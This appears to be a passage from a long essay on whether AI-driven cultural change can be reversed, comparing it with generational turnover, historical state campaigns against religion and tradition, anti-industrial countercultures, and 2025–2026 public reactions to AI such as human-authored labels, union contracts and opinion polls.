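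This supports only half of Planck's remark. A death did open up the field, but the newcomers were mostly established scientists from other fields, and their work didn't radically overturn what came before. Azoulay and colleagues also note that earlier studies found little evidence that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas. The subfields needed room for people with other ideas, whatever their age.

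### What turnover takes away

Generational turnover is usually thought to help keep a culture from getting stuck, because it removes people who will never change their minds, but it also removes those who remember what came before. After the novelists who grew up with horses died, for example, no later generation of novelists could describe harness from memory.

For AI-driven change, these two effects could work in the same direction. If adults mostly keep the views they formed when young, people who grew up without chatbots will resist some of AI's influence for as long as they live. Under the simple sixty-year model, adults who turned 18 before ChatGPT's release in 2022 will still be about half of all adults in the early 2050s, but very few will be left by the 2080s. Younger people will know the earlier culture from records and from their elders. They can learn a lot this way, since families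 have handed down even beliefs that states banned. But they may not miss that culture, because each generation tends to base its idea of normal on its own youth.

How long the change lasts therefore depends on how long AI keeps influencing young people. Suppose growing up with AI shifts people's views by 30 points, but schools and parents end this influence after ten years. The affected cohorts would make up about 17 percent of adults and move the average by 5 points. That shift would last for most of their lives and disappear as they died. If the influence continued for sixty years, nearly every adult would have grown up with it, and generational replacement would have spread the change through the population even if no one had changed their views as an adult.

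No survey can yet show whether generational turnover is making AI-driven cultural change irreversible. Chatbots have been in wide use for only four years, so nobody who grew up with them from early childhood has reached adulthood.

### Heavy use and growing distrust

Young people are using AI during the years when views form. In late 2025, Pew Research Center reported that 64 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 used chatbots, and about three in ten did so every day. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65 percent of American adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52 percent in early 2025.

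But young Americans are becoming less fond of AI. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, and Cross (2026), in *Young Adults' AI Job Anxiety Peaks, June 2026 Pew Survey*, report on a June 2026 Pew survey. Cross writes that 55 percent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the first majority since Pew began asking in 2021, and that 73 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61 percent in 2024. Tangermann (2026), in *Gen Z Is Turning Against AI in an Incredible Way*, describes a Gallup poll in which only 18 percent of Generation Z, roughly those born since the late 1990s, were hopeful about AI, down nine points from 2025.

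Turnover can't explain a change this fast. In two years, newcomers replace about a sixth of the people aged 18 to 29. For this alone to raise the group's average by 12 points, the newcomers would have to average 72 points higher than the people they replaced. Most of the rise in worry about jobs must therefore come from people changing their minds, and they could change them again if the job market improved. The rise doesn't come mainly from people losing work themselves, either. *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) reports that in a poll of 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34, 3 percent said they had lost a job because of AI and 24 percent said they knew someone who had been affected.

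Distrust hasn't stopped people from using AI. *Gen Z believes using AI is making their colleagues dumb and lazy* (Rogelberg) describes a Wharton-led survey in which nearly 80 percent of Generation Z respondents said AI makes people lazier, although their own use had grown. In Rainie and Anderson's survey of users of all ages, 39 percent said they were becoming too dependent on language models for answers, and 22 percent had felt manipulated. *'Gen Z uses AI the way their grandparents smoked'* (Hale, 2026) describes students who use AI under pressure, many of whom would choose to have it banned.

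Like the students who would have paid to have everyone's TikTok account shut down, students who dislike AI seem to lack a way to quit more than the desire to, since a student who gives it up alone may fall behind classmates who don't. But a student who resents a chatbot can still pick up its habits and learn from it what an essay should sound like.

### If the old never left

MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes two ways advanced AI could end generational change. Death has always limited how long any set of values could stay in power, but digital minds don't age, and people could copy them exactly. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AI system to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies.

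MacAskill's second argument is that moral norms could become entrenched without a dictator. Most of the minds created after advanced AI will probably be artificial, and their makers will be able to choose their preferences. He suggests that moral progress may come through newcomers who haven't been pushed too hard towards existing views, as Planck thought scientific progress did. If each generation designs its successors to share its moral norms, it could entrench those norms just by trying to bring up its successors well.

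The earlier arithmetic shows that the second possibility is more serious. Suppose nobody dies, but the same number of newcomers arrive each year, with views 30 points from those of the original population. After sixty years they make up half the population, and the average has still moved 15 points, instead of 30. If the newcomers arrive with the same views as everyone else, the average doesn't move at all, however many people die. Copying could combine the two effects, because those already in power could add to their own numbers faster than newcomers arrive.

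MacAskill considers the objection that everything in history has eventually changed, and replies that past rulers lacked the technology to prevent it. The survey evidence suggests a better objection, that attitudes can sometimes change without older people dying. Most of the recent rise in acceptance of same-sex relationships happened among people who were already adults. A population that never died could presumably have made much of that change too, though Kiley and Vaisey's results suggest that it would change its views this way on few subjects. The evidence from science is less reassuring, since star scientists discouraged newcomers without trying to, and an AI authority that never retired might do the same.

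MacAskill's argument also faces practical doubts. AI companies currently replace their models far more often than human generations turn over, and they can't yet give a model exactly the values they intend, though both could change. For now, no one designs human children, so the argument applies to human culture only if AI systems hold the power or do most of the teaching.

An AI system that lasts could also restore some of what is lost when one generation replaces another. If people recorded the last generation to grow up without chatbots, trained a model on the recordings and kept it unchanged, someone in 2090 could still ask it how that generation settled arguments or wrote to friends.

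## Religions and traditions that states tried to erase

Several twentieth-century governments tried to bring about in one generation cultural change that normally takes sixty years, as younger cohorts replace older ones. They closed churches, rewrote school lessons and penalized parents for teaching their children the old ways. Later these governments fell or changed course, and the pressure stopped. Social scientists treat such episodes as natural experiments, in which a government rather than a researcher applies a treatment to a population and then withdraws it. The episodes lasted years or decades and affected nearly everyone, including children who had never known anything else.

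These cases also have serious flaws as experiments. Nobody chose at random which countries would suppress a tradition, and people living under a dictatorship have good reason to lie to pollsters. The well-known cases are also a biased sample, because a tradition that a state destroyed completely has no followers left to study. The Cathars of medieval southern France, for example, believed that only one of their "perfects" could make another. In 1321 the authorities burned the last known perfect in Languedoc, and after that nobody could revive the faith under its own rules.

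### Seventy years of Soviet atheism

The Soviet Communist Party promoted "scientific atheism", an official doctrine with its own lecturers, holidays and wedding ceremonies. The party also executed clergy, put anti-religious lessons into schools and closed most churches, as Froese (2004) recounts in *Forced Secularization in Soviet Russia*. Of the 54,000 Russian Orthodox churches open in 1914, only 4,200 remained in 1941.

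The head of the League of Militant Atheists expected the 1937 census to show how well the Soviet campaign against religion was working. Instead, at the height of Stalin's terror, just over 56 percent of people told census takers that they were believers. Officials abandoned the analysis and never asked about religion in a census again.

Worship was easier to suppress than belief. Russians' later recollections of their childhoods suggest that only 4 percent of parents attended church in 1970, and that half of those families brought their children. In Western Europe, children attended at least as often as their parents, so Russian churchgoers who left their children at home were probably protecting them.

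After the Soviet Union collapsed, many Russians returned to Orthodox Christianity. Pew Research Center's *Religious Belief and National Belonging in Central and Eastern Europe* (2017) shows that the share who called themselves Orthodox rose from 37 percent in 1991 to 71 percent in 2015. Across the former Soviet Union, about 100 million people joined a religious group for the first time in roughly the three decades to 2004, according to Froese's *After Atheism* (2004). The share of Russians who were convinced atheists fell to about 5 percent.

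Froese concludes that most people had believed in God all along and that many had hidden it, but other survey figures from Pew Research Center don't fit this well. Only 38 percent of Russians said they believed in God in 1991, when they had much less to fear, compared with 56 percent in 2008. Many people had probably lost their belief, or never had any, and came to believe after the campaign ended. If so, Russia is stronger evidence of reversibility than Froese's account implies, because belief spread again even among people who hadn't secretly kept it.

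Churchgoing recovered much less. The share of Russians attending at least once a month was 2 percent in 1991, 9 percent in 1998 and 7 percent in 2008. In Pew's 2017 report, 6 percent of Russia's Orthodox Christians said they went every week.

More recent polls show conflicting trends. Goble (2025), in *After Falling from 80 Percent in 2010 to 65 Percent in 2020*, reports that the Orthodox share had rebounded to 73 percent in surveys by the Levada Center, an independent pollster. The Pillar's *Survey: Fewer Russians identify as Orthodox* (2026) describes a different poll in which the share had fallen to 65 percent. In that poll, the proportion of Orthodox Russians who take communion monthly had risen from 2 percent in 2011 to 5 percent in 2026, so a small committed group seems to be growing within a much larger one that is Orthodox mostly in name.

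### What counts as recovery

Whether Russian Orthodoxy recovered depends on whether one means people calling themselves Orthodox, believing, or going to church every week. Calling oneself Orthodox came back fastest, perhaps because it takes no effort. Learning the fasts and the liturgy takes years and usually requires someone to learn from.

The Orthodox identity that returned in Russia was also a national one. In Pew's survey, most Russians said that being Orthodox is important to being "truly Russian", and about a quarter of those with no religion agreed.

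But low attendance isn't necessarily a lasting effect of communism. Froese notes that Russians went to church surprisingly little by European standards even under the tsars, when the Orthodox Church was an arm of the state. Anyone who assumes that Russian churches were full before communism will therefore overestimate how much attendance has fallen.

### East Germany stayed secular

East Germany's campaign against religion lasted about forty years and killed far fewer people, but its effects have been much more durable. In *Can the State Accelerate the Secular Transition?*, Stolz, Pollack and De Graaf (2020) use West Germany as a comparison group. Between 1950 and 1990, the share of people without a religion rose from 7.6 to 69.3 percent in the East, and from 3.7 percent to between 11 and 12 percent in the West.

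The East German state tried to erase religion mainly through schools and careers. In 1954 it introduced the *Jugendweihe*, a secular coming-of-age ceremony held at the same age, 14, and the same time of year as Protestant confirmation. Teenagers who refused it often lost their chance of higher education. Participation rose from less than 1 percent in 1953 to 99 percent in 1960. Baptisms also fell, from 85.8 percent of births in 1950 to 28.3 percent in 1970.

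Some 3.4 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, and believers may have been more likely to go. Stolz and colleagues calculate that even if all of them had been religious, their departure would account for only 1.7 percentage points of the 17.6-point rise in the non-religious share during those years.

When the East German regime fell, baptisms increased slightly for a while, but there was no revival. More people left the churches just after reunification than at any time under communism, mainly because members now had to pay church tax. In surveys of Protestants and people without a religion between 1992 and 2012, 47.6 percent of East Germans had never had a religion, compared with 6.1 percent of West Germans.

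Stolz and colleagues then compared churchgoing on a five-point scale. West Germans scored 0.84 points higher, but the gap shrank to 0.07 once the researchers took account of whether people had a religion. Part of this is true almost by definition, since people without a religion seldom go to church. But it also suggests that East Germans who remained Protestant went to church about as often as Protestants in the West. The practice seems to have survived fairly intact in the minority of families that kept passing it on.

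### How an imposed view became people's own

*"Forced" Secularity?* (Wohlrab-Sahr, 2011) reports on interviews with 24 East German families, most with three generations present, and about as many individuals. One family compared the *Jugendweihe* to a vaccination, something everybody simply had. A mother recalled that science lessons had convinced her religion was nonsense, and said she had become an atheist but not a Communist.

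Wohlrab-Sahr argues that the state succeeded because it built on a much older idea, the Enlightenment's conflict between science and faith. People could therefore reject the government and keep the atheism. The youngest people she interviewed were about 13 or 14 when the regime collapsed. They were often curious about what might come after death but rarely became religious.

This is a real example of a self-endorsing change. The government started it with threats, but many of the people it threatened, and their children, came to approve of the result for their own reasons. Wohlrab-Sahr acknowledges that interviews held fifteen years after the regime fell can't establish why somebody left the church in 1958. The interviews are better evidence of why that person didn't go back.

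### Attitudes that parents passed on

Communist rule also changed what East Germans expected of government. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, found that after reunification East Germans favoured state intervention more than West Germans did, especially older East Germans, who had lived under communism longest. According to NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, about a third of the difference arose because the East had become poorer and now gained from redistribution. The gap was narrowing, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that it would close in one to two generations, or 20 to 40 years.

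That estimate now looks optimistic. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) added a survey from 2017 and found that convergence had slowed considerably. East Germans were still 9.8 percentage points more likely to say that the state should support people who fall ill, and this gap had shrunk by only 1.5 points in fifteen years. At that rate it would take another 98 years to close. Straight-line forecasts like this are unreliable, as the earlier one showed, but people who had answered all three surveys hardly converged after 2002. Most of the later convergence came from younger people replacing older ones.

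The old division persisted even among people born in the 1990s. Among roughly 870 of them, those with at least one East German parent were more in favour of state support on all five questions, though the difference was statistically significant on only two. Being born in the East made no clear difference. The sample is small, but the results suggest that children got these attitudes more from their parents than from where they lived.

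In China, families of the old elite preserved advantages that the state had tried to destroy. The Communist government took land from landlords and rich peasants around 1950, and during the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976 it closed universities and attacked educated people. According to *Persistence through Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020), this made the population more equal and more culturally alike for a time. But the grandchildren of the old elite earn 16 percent more than others and have over 11 percent more years of schooling, according to a later version of the paper, *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (2020).

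These grandchildren are also more in favour of markets and education, less troubled by inequality, and more inclined to think that hard work leads to success. The researchers conclude that families handed down knowledge, skills and values, but they also find that networks of relatives survived, and it is hard to say how much of the advantage came from each. The families regained an advantage in a new economy, but not their estates. Still, a parent can teach a child to take schoolwork seriously without needing a building or a book, and without anyone outside the family noticing.

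### Cambodian court dance

The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for less than four years, from 1975 to 1979, but came close to ending the country's court dance for good. By some estimates, as many as 90 percent of professional artists died. Dancers start training as small children, and each specialises in one kind of role, such as a princess, a giant or a monkey. With only a handful of survivors, there could easily have been nobody left who knew a particular role.

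One of the survivors was Chea Samy, a sister-in-law of the Khmer Rouge leader Pol Pot, who had joined the palace troupe as a girl in the 1920s. When the School of Fine Arts reopened in the early 1980s, she and a few other teachers pieced the dances together from what each remembered and taught them to a new group of children, many of them orphans. Dancers in refugee camps and in exile were also teaching, including Princess Buppha Devi, formerly the royal troupe's leading dancer and later Cambodia's minister of culture.

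All three conditions of recovery were barely met. Dancers learned from surviving teachers, who could correct details such as the angle of a wrist. If the Khmer Rouge had stayed in power as long as the East German Communists, nearly all of those teachers would have died, and later dancers would have had to learn from films and photographs.

The teachers restored the tradition as Queen Kossamak's dancers had learned it, a version she had already changed. In the middle of the century she had shortened many of the dances, brought in men to play the monkeys and helped create the *apsara* dance that tourists now know best.

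### Japan's hidden Christians

Japan's rulers banned Christianity throughout the country in 1614, and by 1644 they had executed the last priest. Some villagers around Nagasaki and on the nearby islands kept the faith in secret, without any clergy, for more than 220 years. In 1865 a group of them went to a new church in Nagasaki and told its French priest, Bernard Petitjean, that they shared his faith.

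They managed this partly because Catholic doctrine allows a layperson to baptize in an emergency, so unlike the Cathars, they could still make new members after their last priest was gone. But nobody could say Mass, hear confession or check what they taught. Villagers memorized prayers whose Latin and Portuguese words they no longer understood. Their retelling of the Bible, *The Beginning of Heaven and Earth*, which they wrote down in the 1820s, turns Pontius Pilate into two men.

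The Japanese government stopped enforcing its ban on Christianity in 1873, and perhaps half of the hidden Christians joined the Catholic Church. Others refused. The priests wanted them to give up household altars and rites that their ancestors had risked their lives to keep, and the Church's version of the faith was unfamiliar to them.

Both the Church and the villagers could claim to have kept the original religion. The Church had preserved the doctrine, with its own changes, and the villagers had passed down their teaching without a break. But neither still had Japanese Christianity as it was in the sixteenth century. The Church's records were closer to the original doctrine, and the villagers were perhaps closer to what it had been like to belong.

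### What predicted recovery

A tradition's survival depends more on whether somebody teaches the next generation before the last people who know it die than on how long the state's campaign lasts. Less than four years of persecution nearly ended Cambodian court dance, while Japanese Christianity survived more than two centuries of it. Russians returned to religion and most East Germans didn't, although the Russian campaign was longer. Court dance is more vulnerable than prayer because a grandmother can whisper a prayer at bedtime, but nobody can train a troupe of dancers in secret. Languages that schools once punished children for speaking also depend on being passed on in time.

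Institutions abroad helped the Japanese Catholics and the Cambodian dancers, but East Germany shows that such help is not enough. After 1990, East Germans could turn to a rich church in western Germany with trained clergy who spoke their language, but most didn't want to take up religion again. Detlef Pollack, one of Stolz's co-authors, found that trust in the church fell quickly in the East during the 1990s and suggested that people had come to see it as a Western institution. Resentment of an outside power can strengthen people's attachment to atheism as well as to religion.

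People often kept or returned to a religion because it was part of their national identity. Russians and Poles could treat going back to church, or never leaving it, as part of being Russian or Polish. Stolz and colleagues suggest that Germans couldn't easily do this after Nazism had discredited national pride. They also tentatively offer three other reasons for the East German result: Protestants generally have a weaker religious identity than Catholics, the state applied pressure steadily and avoided creating martyrs, and the churches had already been through one hostile regime.

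Estonia supports part of this explanation. It had the same Soviet rulers as Russia, but most Estonian Christians were Lutheran, and officials introduced a secular summer festival to replace confirmation. According to Froese's figures, church confirmations fell from 10,000 in 1957 to 488 in 1970. Wohlrab-Sahr names Estonia among the few countries about as secular as East Germany. But with so few cases and so many differences between them, nobody can work out how much each factor contributed.

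### How far the comparison with AI holds

Froese (2008) writes in *Dreams of Secularization* that Soviet leaders discovered that banning religion could inspire belief among people who saw the ban as an injustice. A chatbot that helps someone write a condolence letter gives them no such grievance. The Soviet campaign also ended, after which people could say what they liked and churches could reopen. AI-driven change has no equivalent end point. Most people use AI products because they find them useful, so if one company fails, its customers will move to another.

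Of all these campaigns, East Germany's is the most like AI-driven change, because it relied largely on incentives. Parents who believed in God stopped teaching their children to, since it seemed to be in the children's interest. A parent who would rather her son learned to write without AI may reason in much the same way if his classmates get better marks with it. The comparison is uncomfortable because East Germany's campaign also had the most lasting results. But the state also threatened people who refused, so the choice was not really free, and the region's Protestant and Nazi background may explain much of why the results lasted longer there.

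West Germany is a better example of change that people mostly chose. Religion declined there too, far more slowly, and it didn't come back. The sociologist David Voas has proposed that Western and Central European countries all go through such a decline over about two centuries, as each generation of parents passes on a little less religion than it received. Stolz and colleagues found that West Germany fits this pattern well. The end of coercion lets people reverse a change, but they may instead take it further. The Czechs were free to return to church after 1989, yet the share who called themselves Catholic fell from 44 percent in 1991 to 21 percent in 2015.

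In other respects, AI-driven change should be easier to undo, because nobody is melting down church bells or killing the people who know the old practices. A family that wants to live without AI can do so openly, as some religious groups already live without cars and television, and it can check its practices against millions of surviving books. The hidden Christians had to disguise their prayers and had nothing to check them against. For practices that somebody has recorded or still teaches, survival is therefore the condition least at risk.

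A tradition that people can practise openly may still die out for lack of successors. On the islands near Nagasaki, a few groups descended from the hidden Christians have kept practising the old rites into this century. The police no longer bother them, but many of their young people have moved to the cities or lost interest, and one group after another has stopped meeting.

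## Countercultures against mechanization, from Romanticism to AI

People who are free to refuse a change can also organize against it. Since the Industrial Revolution, countercultures (groups that reject the mainstream way of life and try to practise another) have opposed machines or the society that grew up around them. They almost never reversed mechanization. More often they changed laws or tastes in ways that made life with machines somewhat better for everyone, or they kept an older practice going in a niche. A niche can meet all three conditions of recovery on a small scale, because it contains people who know the practice, want it and can afford it.

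### Breaking machines

The Luddites objected to how employers used machines, not to machines as such. English stocking-makers had used knitting frames for two centuries before some of them began smashing frames in 1811. They targeted employers who made cheap, badly finished stockings or hired workers who hadn't served an apprenticeship. In Yorkshire the attackers were mostly croppers, skilled men who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy shears and were losing work to a machine called the shearing frame. The University of Cambridge describes research showing that they were elite craftspeople and that most attacks involved only four to ten people. National Geographic's *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally* mentions the Luddites' complaints about shoddy goods, which resemble today's complaints about AI "slop".

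Christopher Klein writes that the government sent 14,000 soldiers, made machine breaking a capital offence and hanged about two dozen people. The croppers failed to stop the machines. According to one of their petitions, the number of machine-driven shears in Yorkshire rose from 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817, and by then only 763 of 3,378 croppers had full-time work. A generation later the trade had almost disappeared.

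Machine breaking once worked, at least for a while. In 1830 farm labourers in southern and eastern England destroyed several hundred threshing machines, which had taken away their main winter work. The courts transported nearly 500 of them to Australia, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that many farmers did without the machines for years afterwards. Farm labour was so cheap that the machines had saved farmers little. People can easily give up a technology that barely pays, which suggests that the easiest AI tools to give up are those that nobody finds very useful.

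Luddism had a less direct legacy in politics. In Lancashire, according to Murray State University, it blended into efforts to build larger trade associations and reform Parliament. Unions became legal in 1824. In 1833 Parliament barred most textile mills from employing children under nine, and in 1847 it limited women and teenagers to ten hours of work a day. These factory laws left the mills in place but restricted how owners could run them. The machine breakers deserve only part of the credit, since clergymen and Tory landowners also campaigned for the laws.

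### Changing taste and law

Lord Byron spoke in the House of Lords against the death penalty for destroying textile machines, but most Romantic writers objected more broadly that industrial society treated nature as raw material and people as parts of a machine. They responded mainly with poems, paintings and long walks. By the 1830s, a generation after William Wordsworth's first major poems, admiring mountains was common among the middle class.

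Wordsworth campaigned in 1844 against a railway to Windermere, in the Lake District. It opened three years later and brought crowds to see the scenery his poems had made popular. But he had also called the district "a sort of national property" in his guidebook, and later campaigners took up the idea. One of them, the local clergyman Hardwicke Rawnsley, helped found the National Trust in 1895. The Trust now owns about a fifth of the Lake District.

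The Arts and Crafts movement, which began in Britain in the later nineteenth century, opposed ugly factory goods and the division of labour that left workers no say in what they made. Its best-known figure, the designer and socialist William Morris, revived natural dyes that synthetic ones had almost replaced. He learned the methods from old manuals and months of practice at a Staffordshire dyeworks. His goods were expensive, and he complained of "ministering to the swinish luxury of the rich".

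Price also hurt C. R. Ashbee's Guild of Handicraft, a workshop cooperative that moved from London to the Cotswold town of Chipping Campden in 1902 and went into liquidation within six years. The department store Liberty sold similar silverware, partly machine-made, for less. One guild silversmith, George Hart, stayed in the town, and his descendants still work there.

A generation after Morris, his ideas had more influence on factories than on workshops. The Deutscher Werkbund, a German association founded in 1907, brought designers and manufacturers together to make better goods, largely by machine. Morris would probably have seen this as a defeat for his hopes about work, although it clearly improved what mechanization offered buyers.

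### Trying to live differently

Lebensreform, or "life reform", was a loose German movement that began in the late nineteenth century and opposed crowded cities, factory food and conventional medicine. Its followers took up vegetarianism, nudism and natural healing, and some founded settlements. In 1893 a group of vegetarians started one called Eden outside Berlin and lived by growing fruit. It soon admitted meat eaters, and it still exists.

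By the 1920s German cities were larger than ever, but health-food shops and nudist clubs had become a familiar part of life. Some branches of the movement had drifted towards racial nationalism, and the Nazis later absorbed some of its organisations and banned others. A counterculture can preserve a practice even when its reasons for the practice change greatly.

In the 1960s and 1970s, hundreds of thousands of young Americans joined communes or took up small-scale farming to protest consumerism, the Vietnam War and industrial agriculture. Most communes closed within a few years. One of the largest, The Farm in Tennessee, had well over a thousand residents around 1980. It gave up its shared economy in 1983 while heavily in debt, and now has about 200 residents. Unlike Amish children, children raised in the communes seldom stayed.

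Organic food outlasted the communes. Growers wrote standards and set up certifiers, Congress passed a law in 1990 requiring a national standard, and organic products now account for about 6 percent of American food sales. The communes also had a link to computing that would have surprised many of the people who moved to the land. Stewart Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog* supplied them with tools and advice, and the historian Fred Turner has traced how Brand and others around him helped shape the early culture of personal computing.

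### How far a niche can grow back

American brewing has had one of the most successful revivals on record. The country had just over 4,100 breweries in 1873 and fewer than 100 in 1978, and it did not pass its old record until 2015 (Kell, *America Has More Breweries Than Ever Before*, 2015). By 2025 there were 9,578 craft breweries (Axios, *Craft beer's decline sets new records in 2025*, 2026).

The number of breweries makes the recovery look larger than it was. In 1873 there was one brewery for roughly every 10,000 Americans, compared with one for every 37,000 now. Craft brewers produced 13.3 percent of the country's beer by volume in 2025, Beer Street Journal reports. The niche may also have passed its peak. Craft production fell by 5.1 percent that year, slightly less than total beer production. Brewers Journal's *Volumes down but confidence up in US brewing sector* counts 9,344 breweries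 in June 2026, 1.8 percent fewer than a year earlier.

The new brewers didn't have to rediscover the older styles, because Britain, Belgium and Germany had never stopped making them. Jack McAuliffe, who opened New Albion in California in 1976, had come to like British ales while serving with the US Navy in Scotland, and he built much of his brewery from old dairy equipment. Congress legalised home brewing in 1978, which gave later brewers somewhere to practise. The new brewers also needed enough customers willing to pay more for their beer than for a mass-market lager.

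Vinyl records fell further, from about 340 million LPs shipped by American record companies in 1978 to fewer than a million in 2006. Sales then grew for nineteen years in a row, reaching 46.8 million in 2025, according to RIAA's *Paid Subscriptions Reach $6.4 Billion, 55.3% of Total US Revenue*. That is about a seventh of the 1978 figure. Vinyl brought in just over $1 billion of the industry's $11.5 billion in revenue in 2025, while streaming brought in 82 percent.

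For years, old machinery was the main limit on vinyl production. Fortune (2022) described a shortage of pressing plants, ageing equipment and high prices for new records. In 2020, a fire in California destroyed one of the world's only two factories making the lacquer discs used to cut masters. Engineers have since built new presses, but they had old ones to copy at first.

It is unclear what the vinyl revival has brought back. In a survey by the data company Luminate, only about half of Americans who had recently bought vinyl owned a record player. Music Business Worldwide's *US wholesale recorded music revenue reached $11.5B in 2025* notes that a single Taylor Swift album sold more than 1.6 million vinyl copies in 2025, so part of the market is fans buying souvenirs of music they stream. People who seek out older, more human things often choose an earlier technology, such as the LP, which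 descends from the recordings that the bandleader John Philip Sousa thought would ruin amateur music.

Both revivals began while the equipment still existed and some people still knew how to use it, and both served people with money to spare. They restored a practice for those who wanted it but left the mainstream mostly unchanged.

### The reaction to AI in 2025 and 2026

Writers' organisations have started labelling books as human-written. The Authors Guild's *Human Authored Certification* lets American authors certify that a human wrote a book's text. Britain's Society of Authors launched its own version in March 2026 and had signed up over 1,400 authors and 2,000 books by September (Dillon, 2026, *Human Authored*). Those authors make up about one in nine of the society's members. The Writers' Union of Canada followed in November.

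According to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026), the Canadian scheme still lets authors use AI for research and outlining. Austrian publishers considered an AI-free sticker, decided it was unworkable, and wrote a duty to disclose AI use into a model contract instead.

Music companies disagree about whether to ban AI music or label it. In January 2026 the music shop Bandcamp banned music made wholly or substantially by generative AI, and The Decoder's *Bandcamp bans AI-generated music* reports that the shop may remove tracks on suspicion alone. In July, trade groups including the main American record-industry association proposed two voluntary tags. "AI-Generated" would cover songs in which a machine supplied the lead vocal or main instrument, and "AI-Assisted" those in which people kept creative control, according to ArtistDirect's *Global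 Music Industry Launches AI-Generated Music Labels* (2026). Deezer's planned filter would let each listener choose whether to hear AI tracks.

Unions have won more binding terms. American screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and got a contract that bars studios from making them use AI. Video-game performers then struck for nearly a year, and their 2025 contract requires companies to get consent before making digital replicas of them. Like the factory laws, both contracts limit how employers may use the technology but don't keep it out of the industry.

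Religious leaders have compared AI to industrialization. In January 2025 the Vatican said in its document *Antiqua et Nova* that AI should complement human intelligence, not replace it. That May, Pope Leo XIV said he had taken his name partly from Leo XIII, who wrote about workers' rights in 1891, because AI was bringing another industrial revolution.

Some groups avoid the devices. Teenagers in Brooklyn founded the Luddite Club in 2021 to meet without smartphones. The Offline Club, which began in Amsterdam in 2024 and has spread to other European cities, has people hand in their phones before an evening of reading or talking. These groups object mainly to phones and social media, though their phone-free time is also free of chatbots.

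### What people say and what they use

The organized groups are small, but unease about AI is widespread. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

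Unease and use have moved quite differently. The table combines Pew Research Center's figures on concern, from Park, with those on use from Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*:

| Year | More concerned than excited about AI | Use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 52% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 44% |

Pew changed its question about use in 2026, so the most recent change in use is uncertain. Use still more than doubled while concern stayed level, so familiarity doesn't seem to have reassured people.

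This isn't necessarily hypocrisy, since many of the worried may be among the roughly half of American adults who told Pew they don't use chatbots. But 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 49 percent used chatbots, so at least 12 percent did both. Some of these people have little choice, since 38 percent of employed adults use chatbots for work. Others may think a tool is good for them but bad for society, which is a consistent view. In the same survey, 40 percent expected AI to harm society over the next twenty years, but only 31 percent expected it to harm them personally.

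The polls are also weak evidence that people want to restore anything in particular. Someone can fear for her job or want stricter laws without wanting to write her own letters again. Buying decisions would be better evidence. Once Deezer's filter is available, the share of listeners who switch it on will be stronger evidence than the share who told pollsters they would like one.

### Whether AI could defeat its own counterculture

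This reaction may do worse than earlier ones, partly because AI can imitate whatever the counterculture makes. In 2025 The Velvet Sundown, a band with a warm 1970s rock sound, gained about a million monthly listeners on Spotify before its makers admitted that it was an AI project. A listener tired of slick modern pop could have chosen it as an escape.

Industry imitated earlier countercultures too. Liberty undercut Ashbee's silversmiths, and large brewers launched beers that looked like the products of small ones. In 2017, small brewers responded with a seal that only independent breweries may use. The seal works because anyone can look up who owns a brewery, but readers have no such way to check who wrote a paragraph, and an AI system can imitate an artist's letters and interviews in addition to the work.

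The law firm CMS doubts that Bandcamp can enforce its ban on AI music through users' reports, because 97 percent of people in the study critics usually cite couldn't tell AI music from human music. Wendel explains that they heard two AI songs and one real one. If passing meant judging all three correctly, about 12 percent would have passed by guessing, yet only 3 percent did. Either the AI songs were unusually convincing or people tend to assume that a song is human. The result gives no reason to rely on listeners to identify AI music, though it doesn't show that they could never learn to.

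Human work has become hard to verify, and mistakes about who or what made it hurt people. *Should we label books as written by humans?* (Waring, 2026) reports that the publisher Hachette withdrew Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* over suspicions of AI use, which she denies. Hypebot's *'Human-First' Is a Promise Nobody Can Check Yet* (2026) argues that labels for human-made music can't yet be verified either, and a follow-up, *'Human-First' Needs More Than Just a Checkbox* (2026), proposes independent certification.

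John Degen, who helped launch the Canadian book label, instead calls it a promise that an author signs, and has little interest in proving that the promise is true (*What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans*, on his blog The Book (and Bird) Room, 2026). This is fairly reasonable, since readers already trust that a memoir is roughly true, and an author who signs a false declaration risks her reputation and perhaps a lawsuit. A promise works less well for sellers who publish under many invented names and have no reputation to lose.

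Organic food faced a similar problem, since an organic carrot looks like any other. Inspectors visit farms and check records. Most buyers accept the result, although one Missouri farmer sold over $100 million of grain, most of it falsely labelled organic, before prosecutors caught him. The equivalent for books would be inspecting drafts and notes. Books By People's *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World* offers publishers a certification process of this general kind. AI can also fake drafts, so checks may have to begin while the author is still writing.

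Another worry is that people organize their dissent on platforms that AI systems run. The Offline Club recruits largely through Instagram, where it has hundreds of thousands of followers. Morris also spread his socialism with printing presses and railways, but unlike a recommendation algorithm, a press doesn't determine which pamphlets people see. Criticism of AI gets plenty of attention on these platforms, and there is no good evidence that they hide it. If they started to, a movement that depended entirely on them would be in a weak position. The unions, churches and writers' societies have an advantage because they keep their own membership lists and can call a meeting without an algorithm.

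If human work becomes scarce, or people think it has, its value may rise. In six experiments with nearly 3,000 people, Blaine Horton, Michael White and Sheena Iyengar (2023) found that people valued art less when it was labeled as AI-made, even when they couldn't tell it from human art. Comparing the two also made human art seem more creative. This gives artists a reason to document how they work. It also gives dishonest sellers a reason to pass off AI art as human, and that incentive grows with the premium for human work.

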